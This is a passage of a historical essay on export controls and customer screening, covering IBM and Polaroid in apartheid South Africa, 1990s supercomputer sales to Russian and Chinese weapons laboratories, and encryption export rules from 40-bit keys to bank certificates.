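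The policy was also fairly new. In 1976 IBM's vice-chairman, Gilbert Jones, told Congress that a computer company could not stay in South Africa without selling to its government, which accounted for about a third of IBM's sales there. In April 1977 the chairman, Frank Cary, told shareholders that IBM would not bid where it believed a customer would use its products to abridge human rights, but added that IBM could not control what customers did. Leonard saw the policy as something of a departure, because IBM had previously stressed its willingness to sell wherever American law allowed.

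Activists documented several ways around the restrictions. After the 1978 ban, the manager of IBM's subsidiary said that it would keep servicing police and military computers for as long as its stock of parts lasted, although Leonard notes that the rule allowed only two months. The ban did not cover parts made outside the United States, and in 1979 the US embassy reported that most American firms had kept up their sales by using them. In 1978 the police received nine Control Data disk units in a system that ICL had assembled in Britain. Control Data denied responsibility, and the Commerce Department investigated.

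Other accusations were weaker. In 1980 a South African software catalogue advertised an IBM "Law Enforcement System", and activists took this as evidence that IBM was supplying the police. IBM denied that the package was for sale there and could not explain the advertisement. Edwards and Hecht think such a sale was unlikely, because the police mainly used ICL computers and software at the time generally ran only on its maker's computers.

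The harder problem for IBM was that a permitted customer could share with a forbidden one. The South African government had several ways to arrange this:

- Eight agencies had a network of computer sections that would take on work for any government office.
- A central purchasing board ordered equipment for several departments, including the military, and could hide which one would use it.
- A government agency called Infoplan reportedly paid private companies to buy larger computers than they needed, so that it could use the spare capacity in an emergency.
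- A 1970 law let the government order any company in the country to hand over goods that it considered necessary for national security.

The head of computing at Anglo American, a large South African mining company, said in 1978 that American officials could not stop the police and military from sharing spare computer capacity in other government departments.

These were mostly opportunities for sharing, and activists recorded few actual cases. To borrow a mainframe, the police would have had to wait for time on somebody else's computer and perhaps rewrite their programs for it, so refusing them a machine probably hindered them somewhat. Data was much easier to share, because a department could copy a tape or answer a question. IBM could refuse to sell to the police and still run a register whose contents the police might ask for. In 1986 the government merged the two population registers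 and began replacing both the passbook and the Book of Life with one identity book. After that, a supplier could hardly claim to serve only one of the two registers.

Refusing the whole South African government as a customer would have dealt with most of this. The United Presbyterian Church proposed that policy to Control Data's shareholders in May 1978, and the proposal got 4.5 percent of the vote.

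### Polaroid and its distributor

Polaroid, the American maker of instant cameras, tried to refuse sales to the entire South African government. Its ID-2 system produced photographs for identity cards. Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013) recounts that in 1970 Caroline Hunter, a Polaroid chemist, came across a mock-up of a South African passbook in one of the company's laboratories. Hunter and a colleague, Ken Williams, formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement. Polaroid answered in a memo, quoted in Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*, that there was no sign of the government using the ID-2 for apartheid. It said that an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had bought all the systems to resell to industrial firms for employee badges.

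In early October more than 200 people, mostly Polaroid employees, attended a protest rally. On 22 October the company announced that it would stop selling South Africa any product that might directly or indirectly serve apartheid. It had previously barred only sales of its identification system to the government for passbooks, according to *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970), a report in the Harvard Crimson. The workers wanted a complete withdrawal and called for a worldwide boycott five days after the announcement.

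Jones's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* describes how Polaroid then sent four men to South Africa to examine working conditions at Frank & Hirsch and find out how customers were using its products. The company decided to stay. In what it called an experiment, it would keep selling to private customers but not to the government, and would oppose apartheid from within the country. It announced the plan in full-page newspaper advertisements. Hunter, still dissatisfied, told the United Nations in 1971 that people should boycott Polaroid. The company fired Hunter, and Williams left too, though Polaroid said Williams had resigned.

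In 1971 Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* called Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government a ruse, because the company was still supplying its distributor, Frank & Hirsch. In 1977 the Boston Globe reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Frank & Hirsch had been selling film to the government. African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* adds that the film was for passbooks. Polaroid cut its business ties with South Africa on 21 November 1977. UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa* calls it the first major American firm to leave for political reasons.

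Polaroid's management denied having known about the sales. If that is true, the company had relied on a promise that its distributor profited from breaking, and it learned of the breach from a newspaper. DEC had similar trouble with its resellers a few years later. Polaroid had one advantage over a computer maker, because its cameras were useless without fresh film. It could have compared the distributor's film orders with the needs of known private customers, although a modest government purchase might have been hard to spot.

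The experiment still influenced other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2006) argues that it helped inspire the Sullivan Principles of 1977, which urged American firms to treat their South African workers as they would treat workers at home. IBM adopted these principles, hired and promoted black staff, and refused to segregate its bathrooms. This improved some employees' lives but did not address the objection to what customers did with the computers.

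### IBM sells its subsidiary

In October 1986 IBM announced that it would leave too. It still made a profit in South Africa, though the country accounted for less than 1 percent of its $50 billion in sales the year before. The chairman, John Akers, blamed the deteriorating political and economic situation. Jack Clarke, who ran the subsidiary, later told Edwards that top managers were tired of spending so much time defending the company's presence there to Congress and the public.

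Clarke then ran the company that bought IBM's South African business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM to End Its Presence in S. Africa*, the company was set up to benefit the subsidiary's employees and would sell and service IBM machines, with IBM as a major creditor. Randall Robinson, who led the lobbying group TransAfrica, called the sale "not as clean a break as it should be".

These further details come from the plaintiffs in the later lawsuit. Clarke assured customers in newspaper advertisements that the supply of IBM products would not change. In 1987 Akers admitted that IBM was shipping about as much to South Africa as before, but claimed that the new company no longer sold directly to the police or military. IBM's management defeated a shareholder resolution to stop supplying the new company. IBM had kept an option to buy the business back, and in 1994 it regained a majority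 stake.

The sale may have made customer screening worse. IBM no longer had its own staff in the country and relied on an independent distributor to screen customers, the arrangement that had failed at Polaroid. IBM's departure did deprive the government of a prominent American investor, and most other American computer companies soon followed. Edwards and Hecht count this as a success for the campaign. But the sale seems to have done very little to keep IBM computers from the South African state.

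### The apartheid lawsuits

In the early 2000s black South Africans sued dozens of companies in American courts for aiding the crimes of apartheid. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in the United States over violations of international law. By 2015 only IBM and Ford remained as defendants. The judges considered whether the accusations, if true, would be enough for a case, but never tried the facts.

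On 27 July 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for the companies. It considered three accusations against IBM:

- *Training.* The plaintiffs said that IBM had taught officials to make identity documents on its machines. The court replied that IBM's South African subsidiary had done this in South Africa, and the statute did not reach conduct there.
- *The passbook bid.* IBM had sought the 1965 contract but lost it to ICL. Bidding for a contract and losing it did not violate international law.
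- *The Bophuthatswana identity book.* The plaintiffs said that IBM had designed hardware and software in the United States to produce identity books for this homeland, and had installed the system around 1978. The court accepted that this could count as American conduct.

The identity book was the strongest part of the case. It recorded the holder's race and ethnic origin, and people who had lost their South African citizenship needed it for schools, clinics and pensions. The 1978 export ban listed only the police and military, so it probably did not cover the sale. By 1985, the rules also listed homeland bodies.

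The claim failed because the court held that a company is liable for aiding a crime only if it acts with the *purpose* of helping to commit it, and that knowing its product might help is not enough. The judges thought the complaint showed knowledge at most, and found it implausible that IBM had built a system for collecting "innocuous population data" in order to strip people of their citizenship.

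That description is hard to accept for records that sorted people by race under apartheid. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had argued in a brief that IBM customised a system for a use it knew about, as Cisco was accused of doing in China, rather than selling a general-purpose product that a government later misused. This distinction helps in deciding how much a seller should have checked, because a company that designs a customer's database has to learn what the customer will record in it. Under the court's test, though, even a seller that knew exactly what its system was for could escape liability if it only wanted the money.

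Export law was stricter about the seller's state of mind. Under the 1978 rule, a company broke the law if it had reason to know that a computer was going to the police, whatever its motive. The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the purpose test, pointing out that appeals courts elsewhere in the country accepted a lower standard. The justices declined to hear the case in June 2016 (Hurley, 2016, *U.S. top court declines to revive apartheid claims against IBM, Ford*).

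## How screening of supercomputer buyers passed to the sellers in the 1990s

The American rules on South Africa named the customers a computer company had to refuse. For sales to Russia and China in the 1990s, the US government largely left companies to work out which customers were military.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members could not agree on whom to embargo, and they dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over one another's sales. American computer makers complained that licensing was costing them business. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) cites a Sun Microsystems executive who told Congress in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of only 18 months. A slow licence could use up much of that time. President Clinton loosened the controls in 1993 and again in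 January 1996, under changes he had announced the previous October.

### Four tiers of countries

The 1996 rules sorted computers by speed and countries by risk. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which makers calculated from a machine's design. The figure was only a rough guide to the machine's speed on real jobs. An ordinary desktop computer reached about 200 MTOPS in 1997, according to Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*.

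The table shows the four groups of countries, or tiers, that *Export Controls* (1998) describes. The report is by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the executive branch for Congress.

| Tier | Countries | When a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
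| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and suspected developers of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, with refusal the likely answer |

Suppose a Russian geology institute orders a 3,500-MTOPS computer. The speed falls between the two limits for tier 3, so the seller has to decide whether the institute is civilian. If the seller decides that it is, it can ship the computer without government approval. It records the buyer's name, address and intended use, and includes the sale in a quarterly report to the Commerce Department.

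A nuclear weapons laboratory then orders the same model. This time the seller must apply for a licence, and officials will probably refuse. Both orders would need a licence if the computer ran at 8,000 MTOPS, and normally neither would at 1,900. Officials could still block a computer of any speed if they believed it was going to a weapons programme.

For computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the seller's opinion of the buyer determined whether the government saw the order before shipment. If a laboratory falsely called itself a geology institute and the seller believed it, no official had a chance to correct the mistake. Under the détente-era safeguards, officials had approved each sale before the seller's engineers began watching the machine. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, told Congress that the new rules amounted to a "dishonor system, in which the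 exporter makes money if it closes its eyes".

The government soon reviewed far fewer orders. GAO found that the Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal 1995 and only 42 in fiscal 1997. Over the same period, exports rose from about 300 machines a year to more than 3,300. Most went to American allies, but sales to tier 3 countries also rose, from 25 to 171.

### Two Russian weapons laboratories

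Early in 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had acquired American supercomputers. Russia had stopped testing nuclear weapons, and Mikhailov said it would use the machines to keep its arsenal safe and reliable. The machines came from Silicon Graphics and IBM, and neither company had a licence for the sale.

In 1996, Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, sold four computers to the All-Russian Institute for Technical Physics in Snezhinsk. Each ran at about 4,400 MTOPS, well within the range where the need for a licence depended on who the buyer was. The company's head, Edward McCracken, said Russian officials had claimed the computers were for environmental science. He admitted to "serious judgmental errors" and said the company had been naive not to realise that the institute was the nuclear weapons laboratory also known as Chelyabinsk-70.

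Silicon Graphics could easily have found out what the institute did. Johnston notes that the Commerce Department's 1995 directory of Russian defence businesses listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility. By early 1998 the institute's website also described its work on nuclear explosives. The website may have appeared after the sales, but the directory came out the year before them, so the company had reason to know who the customer was even if nobody there knew.

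The company pleaded guilty in 2003 to two felony charges and agreed to pay a $1 million criminal fine, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. It paid another $182,000 to settle civil charges over these sales, illegal exports to Israel, and missing reports on exports to three other countries. The bureau barred it from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban on condition that it commit no further violations there.

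The IBM case involved more deliberate deception. In early 1995, IBM's Moscow subsidiary began negotiating with Russian firms acting for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Prosecutors said the subsidiary already knew that the laboratory did research involving nuclear explosives. In February 1996 the subsidiary applied for a licence to sell the laboratory one model of IBM's RS/6000 computer, and in mid-October the Commerce Department refused. Arms Control Today (1998) reports that the subsidiary had already sold the laboratory 16 RS/6000s of a different model in September, with the help of two Russian companies. It sold one more in November.

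The subsidiary lied to IBM headquarters, saying the computers were for oil-field research, according to court papers described in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). A Russian who worked for IBM then installed at least 16 of them at Arzamas-16. Prosecutors said the parent company had done nothing wrong, but its screening had depended on information from the office that stood to gain from the sale.

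In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty, admitting it had reason to believe that the laboratory would use the computers to design, build or test nuclear weapons. A judge imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, and the Commerce Department added a civil penalty of $171,000. Together the penalties were about four times the $2.1 million the sales had brought in.

The settlement also returned the screening of the subsidiary's customers to the government for two years. During that time, the subsidiary could not deal with nuclear or military customers without permission, or use the exemption that let other sellers ship fast computers without a licence, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998).

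Recovering the computers was harder than punishing the seller. Russian officials believed they had acquired the machines legally. In March 1998 the State Department confirmed that Russia had refused American requests for an inquiry (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Russia Rejects Call for Supercomputer Inquiry*, 1998). Russia also said that American negotiators had promised it access to supercomputers if it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Clinton administration denied this.

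The two governments settled the dispute in September 1999, when they announced that 16 of the computers had moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre in the same town, Sarov. By then, the laboratory had had most of the computers for well over two years. Two months before the settlement, Clinton had announced a new limit of 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Russia. Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* gives the computers' estimated speed as 10,000 MTOPS, which was below the new limit.

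### What sellers could find out

Critics in Congress concluded from these cases that companies lacked the intelligence information they needed to recognise military customers. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, replied that companies could mostly tell without much difficulty which users were military. The Russian cases partly support Reinsch, because neither laboratory was hard to identify. IBM's subsidiary knew who its customer was, and Silicon Graphics failed to check.

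Buyers in China were harder to screen because many state enterprises had close ties to the armed forces. A telephone company, for example, might be buying for itself or for a military network. GAO reported that some officials and company representatives doubted that sellers could tell military from civilian buyers there without information that only the government had.

The Commerce Department published guidance on suspicious signs and offered to research doubtful customers if companies asked. But a company had to have doubts before it would ask. Until June 1997 the department had publicly named only two organisations of concern, Ben-Gurion University in Israel and Bharat Electronics in India. It then named 13 more in five countries. Reinsch explained that publishing names could expose intelligence sources and methods. The government therefore made companies responsible for identifying dangerous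 buyers while withholding some of what it knew about them.

Resellers made screening even harder, as they had for DEC and Polaroid. One company told GAO that it sold computers to foreign firms that resold them to customers it did not know. Another collected end-use statements from its resellers instead of the final users, and some of these statements gave the end use as "resale". A third required resellers by contract to name the final customer and supply an end-use statement from it. GAO's account suggests that companies could have obtained this information more often by insisting on it.

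A reseller could also move a computer between tiers. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor for Sun sold a computer to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which did weapons research for the Chinese military. Hong Kong was in tier 2, so Sun could ship computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS there without a licence. China was in tier 3, where sales to military buyers needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS. The computer went back to the United States that November (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*), a better outcome than in Russia.

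### The argument over whether control was possible

The Clinton administration justified the 1996 rules largely with a study it had commissioned from Stanford University, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They argued that a computer became uncontrollable once tracking it cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. Whether a computer could be controlled depended partly on its size and price, how many the maker had sold, whether it was sold through resellers, and how easily an owner could make it faster. Early supercomputers, which were large and rare and needed constant help from the maker, were much easier to track than small machines that thousands of people bought from dealers.

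Goodman and colleagues thought makers would lose track of a model about two years after its launch, as the first owners replaced their machines and passed them on. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could already no longer be controlled, and that the same would be true of those of 7,000 by 1997. Trying to control anything slower, they warned, would burden American industry and make the control system less credible.

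GAO accepted that technology was making the computers harder to control but found almost no evidence for these limits. The study assumed that some computers were reaching countries of concern despite the controls and that stopping this would cost too much, but it did not estimate the cost. Its threshold for when a model became hard to track ranged from 200 units to several thousand. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries such as China could do with the computers. The study did not include one because, its principal author said, the government had not gathered the necessary data.

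The government's limits were also inconsistent with the study. If machines below 4,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, the government could not enforce a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit.

GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about foreign availability. GAO used the definition in American export law, which counted only foreign machines that were of comparable quality and sold without restriction in sufficient quantity. It found few suppliers that qualified. American companies dominated the market, and their main rivals were in Japan, which had similar controls. Two of the three Japanese rivals said they had sold nothing in tier 3, and the third gave figures only by region. One German firm had made several sales there. China, India and Russia built small numbers of fast computers, but these were of lower quality.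 A companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), adds that American makers could not name any tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign competitor.

The Commerce Department called this test a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. The department was more concerned about computers that American companies had already sold. It said that tens of thousands of powerful machines, and perhaps millions, were in use around the world. Any owner might resell one, and German officials told GAO that they did not enforce American limits on the resale of computers exported without a licence.

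GAO had better evidence than the department about which supercomputers were available in 1998. A Russian or Chinese weapons laboratory that could not buy an American supercomputer would have struggled to find an equivalent elsewhere. The department's concern about resale was reasonable, but when GAO asked for documents to support the department's figures, the department produced none.

The two camps had already argued over a 1990 request by the computer maker Cray for permission to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had built its own supercomputer, which it went on to market in competition with Cray. Supporters of trade blamed the licensing system for creating a competitor. Opponents of proliferation replied that the delay had set back India's nuclear weapons work, and that India would not have needed to build a supercomputer if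 another country had been willing to sell it one. Both may be right, since a refusal can delay a weapons program by several years and still create a competitor.

An Energy Department study completed in June 1998 found that fast computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, especially if a ban stopped nuclear testing. Their tests that May had left India and Pakistan better able to use machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, because simulations need good test data. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so many weapons. A country just starting out could design a crude bomb on a personal computer. This suggests that the customers to worry about most were those with some test data and few good computers, but the government had set its limits more than two years before the study was completed.

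### Ten days to object

Congress partly reversed the 1996 policy in November 1997, in the annual defence authorisation act. From February 1998 a company had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even if it thought the buyer was civilian. The Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. If any did so in writing, the sale needed a licence; otherwise the company could ship.

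Officials could now check each buyer against their intelligence without sharing it with the seller. The administration opposed the change as a limit on the president's authority, and computer companies disliked it too. Johnston thought the ten-day review was a reasonable compromise.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined the first 938 notices, which ran from February 1998 to March 1999:

| Outcome | Notices |
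|---|---|
| Agencies let the sale go ahead without a licence | 828 |
| At least one agency objected, so the sale needed a licence | 101 |
| The department returned the notice as incomplete | 9 |

Of the 101 sales that needed a licence, the department approved 16 and refused 6. It returned the other 79 applications without a decision, because the exporter had withdrawn the request or had not supplied enough information. This blocked those sales unless the exporter applied again, and a licensing officer said very few did. Some exporters sent a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

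These figures are the best available measure of how far companies and officials disagreed about the same customers. The companies had generally taken the buyers to be civilian, and officials objected to about one in nine. That rate overstates the companies' mistakes, because 21 of the objections concerned India and mostly reflected sanctions the United States imposed after the 1998 nuclear tests. Without India, agencies objected to 80 of 899 notices, or about 9 percent. An objection also meant only that an agency suspected the buyer. For instance, the arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because it believed the buyers had close ties to the military.

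Nine of the blocked or delayed sales involved customers that had already received American computers without a licence under the 1996 rules. The Commerce Department said these were less than 3 percent of earlier unlicensed exports. GAO replied that the nine cases showed the new procedure was finding suspect buyers. The number is small, but a seller working alone would probably have supplied these customers again.

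### What an inspector could see

The 1997 law also required the Commerce Department to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. Embassy staff made some of these visits, and the department sent pairs of agents on tours of two or three weeks. Inspectors checked the computer's serial number and location, whether the owner had upgraded it, and who could use it remotely. They also looked for signs of military ownership and for security that seemed too tight for an ordinary business.

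Inspectors on such a visit could not tell what the computer had been calculating. Officials at the US nuclear laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide a computer's use and that the inspectors had no special computer training. An expert could have studied the computer's logs, as American analysts had done under the détente safeguards, but this was costly and intrusive. Commerce officials said in 1998 that they no longer reviewed these logs. They had also made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, even where a licence allowed it.

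GAO found that in the law's first year, companies exported 390 computers that required an inspection, and the department completed 104 inspections. Only one of these was in China, which had received 191 of the computers. China refused all inspections until June 1998, when it agreed to allow them only for later shipments that had a Chinese end-user certificate. The department did not require exporters to obtain these certificates until February 1999, so another 82 computers sent to China could not be inspected.

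All 104 completed inspections were favourable. But in another case, still open, inspectors found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Inspections could reveal this kind of diversion, but they were much less useful for detecting an approved owner who ran weapons calculations at night.

The department complained that the required visits took staff away from investigations, and that falling prices would soon make it impossible to inspect every machine. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers that were by then considered too slow to need controls.

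### Faster chips and clusters

The speed limits went out of date even faster. This table, based on figures from GAO and McLoughlin and Fergusson, shows when a sale to Russia or China needed a licence:

| Date of announcement or rule | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 2,000 MTOPS | Above 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | Above 6,500 | Above 12,300 |
| August 2000 | Above 28,000 | Above 28,000 |
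| January 2001 | Above 85,000 | Above 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Above 190,000 | Above 190,000 |

By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996, a seller would have needed a licence to sell the fastest of these even to a Russian geology institute. The separate limit for military buyers ended in August 2000, so sellers had much less reason to distinguish them from civilians.

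Officials based the new limits on what the market would soon offer. In August 2000 they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military uses for computers up to that speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report to Congress discussed only 22 of them and did not assess what any would mean for national security. A limit chosen this way reflects what a government thinks it can control, but a weapons designer may need much less computing power. Any rule based on an amount of computing power has the same problem, including the American one of 2026.

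A buyer could also get around the limits by upgrading a machine. Johnston describes reports from 1997 that Chinese buyers had bought computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit, and then added circuit boards that took them well above it. GAO asked government agencies about such violations the next year, and the agencies offered no evidence of any. But the method was practical, because makers had designed some computers so that customers could add processors themselves.

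*Clustering* did more damage to the controls. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a fast network. By 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy, and GAO concluded in 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective. An Indian organisation on the Commerce Department's list of risky buyers was already advertising a computer design based on clusters. Sellers of the parts would have had little reason for suspicion, since each order might be for a few office computers.

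A cluster was not a complete substitute for a supercomputer. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best large machines, and Los Alamos officials said clusters were harder to run than to build. Some calculations could not be split among many computers, so controls on large machines could still have worked for those.

GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing the system. One was to rate each computer at the highest speed its owner could reach by adding processors, which would have dealt with upgrades but not clusters. Another was to control the equipment that linked computers, but factories around the world already made it. A third, remote monitoring, needed the owner's cooperation and even then could not distinguish a weapons calculation from a civilian one. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls on fast computers.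 Congress kept its notice and inspection requirements, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing them.

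## Encryption export rules and weaker products for foreign customers

Computer makers in the 1990s had to ship each machine to an address, but encryption software could cross a border over the internet in minutes, and anyone with a copy could make more. For most of the decade, American vendors dealt with this by selling foreign customers a deliberately weakened product, which meant they didn't have to check who each of those customers was.

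Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that after the Second World War the market for encryption was almost entirely military. The United States therefore classed all encryption as a munition. The State Department issued export licences and took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. By the 1990s businesses needed encryption too, but officials had no good way to tell a military product from a civilian one, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

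Munitions licences were poorly suited to mass-market software. Each licence had to name the actual customer, but software companies often sold through dealers who did not know who was buying or would not say. Approval took weeks or months. The munitions law also did not consider whether comparable products were available from foreign suppliers.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed that products using either of two RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and Canada and a 40-bit version everywhere else. The weaker version became known as *export-grade* encryption. Netscape did not have to distinguish between foreign customers, so a hospital in Paris got the same protection as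 a foreign army.

Many Americans got weak encryption as well. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two compatible versions of a product was expensive. Selling both also showed foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to value the controls at least as much for weakening encryption at home as for their effect abroad.

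### What 40 bits meant

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut can run a *brute-force* search, trying the keys one by one, and will on average find the right one about halfway through.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of a 40-bit Netscape session and challenged others to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, ran a search on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. They tried an average of 850,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days. A team in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found it two hours earlier. At Doligez's speed, a complete search would take this long:

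| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 13 trillion trillion years |

Doligez had used machines that universities and a research institute already owned. Netscape replied that breaking one session took at least $10,000 of computing time, but in January 1996 a student at MIT did it on a single graphics computer for an estimated $584. The 56-bit figure also fell in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. But even a computer a billion times faster than Doligez's network would need about 13 million billion years to try every 128-bit key.

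The 40-bit limit didn't fully satisfy the NSA either. An interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out that if even a few percent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the agency could have broken any one of them but would have struggled to choose which ones to break.

### Download pages

A vendor that put its full-strength version online had to keep foreigners from downloading it. MIT faced this problem with PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Schiller (1996), who ran the download site in his spare time, described the procedure on a mailing list. Users first answered questions about export law and the software licence. The server then looked up the name of the user's computer and accepted names ending in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. It refused everyone else, including Americans with .net or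 .org addresses, unless Schiller had put their site on a list of exceptions. About 20 people a day wrote to ask to be added. A foreign company with a .com address, however, could pass the check.

Netscape asked for a name, a postal address, an email address and a telephone number. Weinstein (1996), a Netscape employee, explained that to get the State Department's permission, the company had agreed to collect these details and keep them in case law enforcement needed them. The server also checked whether the answers were consistent, and it rejected Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, who had entered a New York area code with a Cleveland address. A foreigner who copied an entry from an American phone book would have passed that check. Green (1996) told Junger not to bother next time, because foreign download sites already had the American version. Robichaux (1996) noted with approval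 that later that year the American version was also on a disc inside a $49 book. The book had a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on its back cover.

Microsoft tried to work out where each user was by comparing the user's internet address with the registration records of the user's internet provider. Its server refused the download if the two did not match. Microsoft's *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer* (1997) warns that the server could refuse legitimate users whose provider had set up its addresses differently, or whose office network hid their addresses. The company said it was responsible for limiting the download to American and Canadian citizens, but an internet address does not show a user's citizenship.

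These download checks inconvenienced honest users but could do little to keep the software from foreigners, because a single foreigner who got through could copy it for all the others.

### How PGP spread

PGP was in use abroad long before MIT started checking addresses. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote it, released it free in June 1991 because he feared Congress would require encryption makers to build in government access. It spread around the world and became the usual way to encrypt email. Human rights groups, including Amnesty International, used it to protect their people overseas.

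The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export, according to the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a lawsuit against the controls. Exporting such software without a licence was punishable by up to 51 months in prison, Arthur reported in The Independent. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

By then MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that the book was free of export controls. Zimmermann says the department never answered. Officials had allowed other books of encryption code to be exported, but when the engineer Phil Karn asked to export essentially the same code as one of them on a floppy disk, they ruled the disk a defence article. In 1997 Zimmermann's company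 openly took advantage of this difference in how books and disks were treated. It published the code for PGP 5.0 as books and exported them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into working software (Antonomasia, 1997, *Text Formatting in Literary Works*).

PGP shows that export controls could not keep strong encryption from people who went looking for it. But most people never installed PGP and used whatever encryption came with their browser, which abroad was still limited to 40 bits. People who say that export controls on software always fail often cite PGP, and a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors, applied their argument to AI models in 2026.

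### Certificates for approved banks

Banks wanted to offer online accounts to customers abroad who had these browsers. In May 1997 the Commerce Department announced it would allow stronger encryption for financial transactions. It trusted banks because they had explicit legal duties and had consistently given investigators access to transaction records when lawfully asked.

Netscape had permission for its version of the system by June, according to the company announcement that Glenn (1997), in *Netscape, 128-bit export*, passed on to a mailing list. Microsoft (1997) launched its own that September with more than 20 banks, among them Wells Fargo and Inverlat of Mexico. The system worked like this:

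1. The vendor shipped its export browser with the 128-bit code already inside but switched off, as the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* explains.
2. A bank applied for a special *certificate*, a digital document that proves a website's identity. Only a few companies could issue these, and they signed contracts promising to give them only to authorised users, according to a paper by Baily and a co-author.
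3. The issuer checked the bank. VeriSign, the first company to issue the certificates, confirmed that the applicant existed, that it had the right to use its web address, and that the government had approved it, as InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates* reports. The price started at $895 a year.
4. The bank installed the certificate on its web server.
5. When a customer connected, the browser read the certificate and looked for an approved issuer and a special marker.
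6. If it found both, it switched on the strong code and negotiated a second, 128-bit connection over the first one, a step that NetIQ's *Using Step-Up Cryptography* describes. With any other website, it stayed at export strength.

Nobody had to check the bank's customers. VeriSign had to judge only a small number of institutions, which had regulators, offices and a reason to keep their approval, whereas a vendor with a download page had to judge millions of strangers from what they typed. The design also limited what customers could do with the strong encryption. A drug trafficker could use it to reach a bank, which kept readable records that the police could demand, but could not use it to write to another trafficker.

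The certificate scheme's one technical weakness was that every foreign user already had the strong code. Fortify, a free Australian program, altered export copies of Netscape to use full-strength encryption with any site that supported it. Even so, the certificates were the best screening device of the period, because they gave honest customers what they needed at little cost and relied on checks that somebody could carry out.

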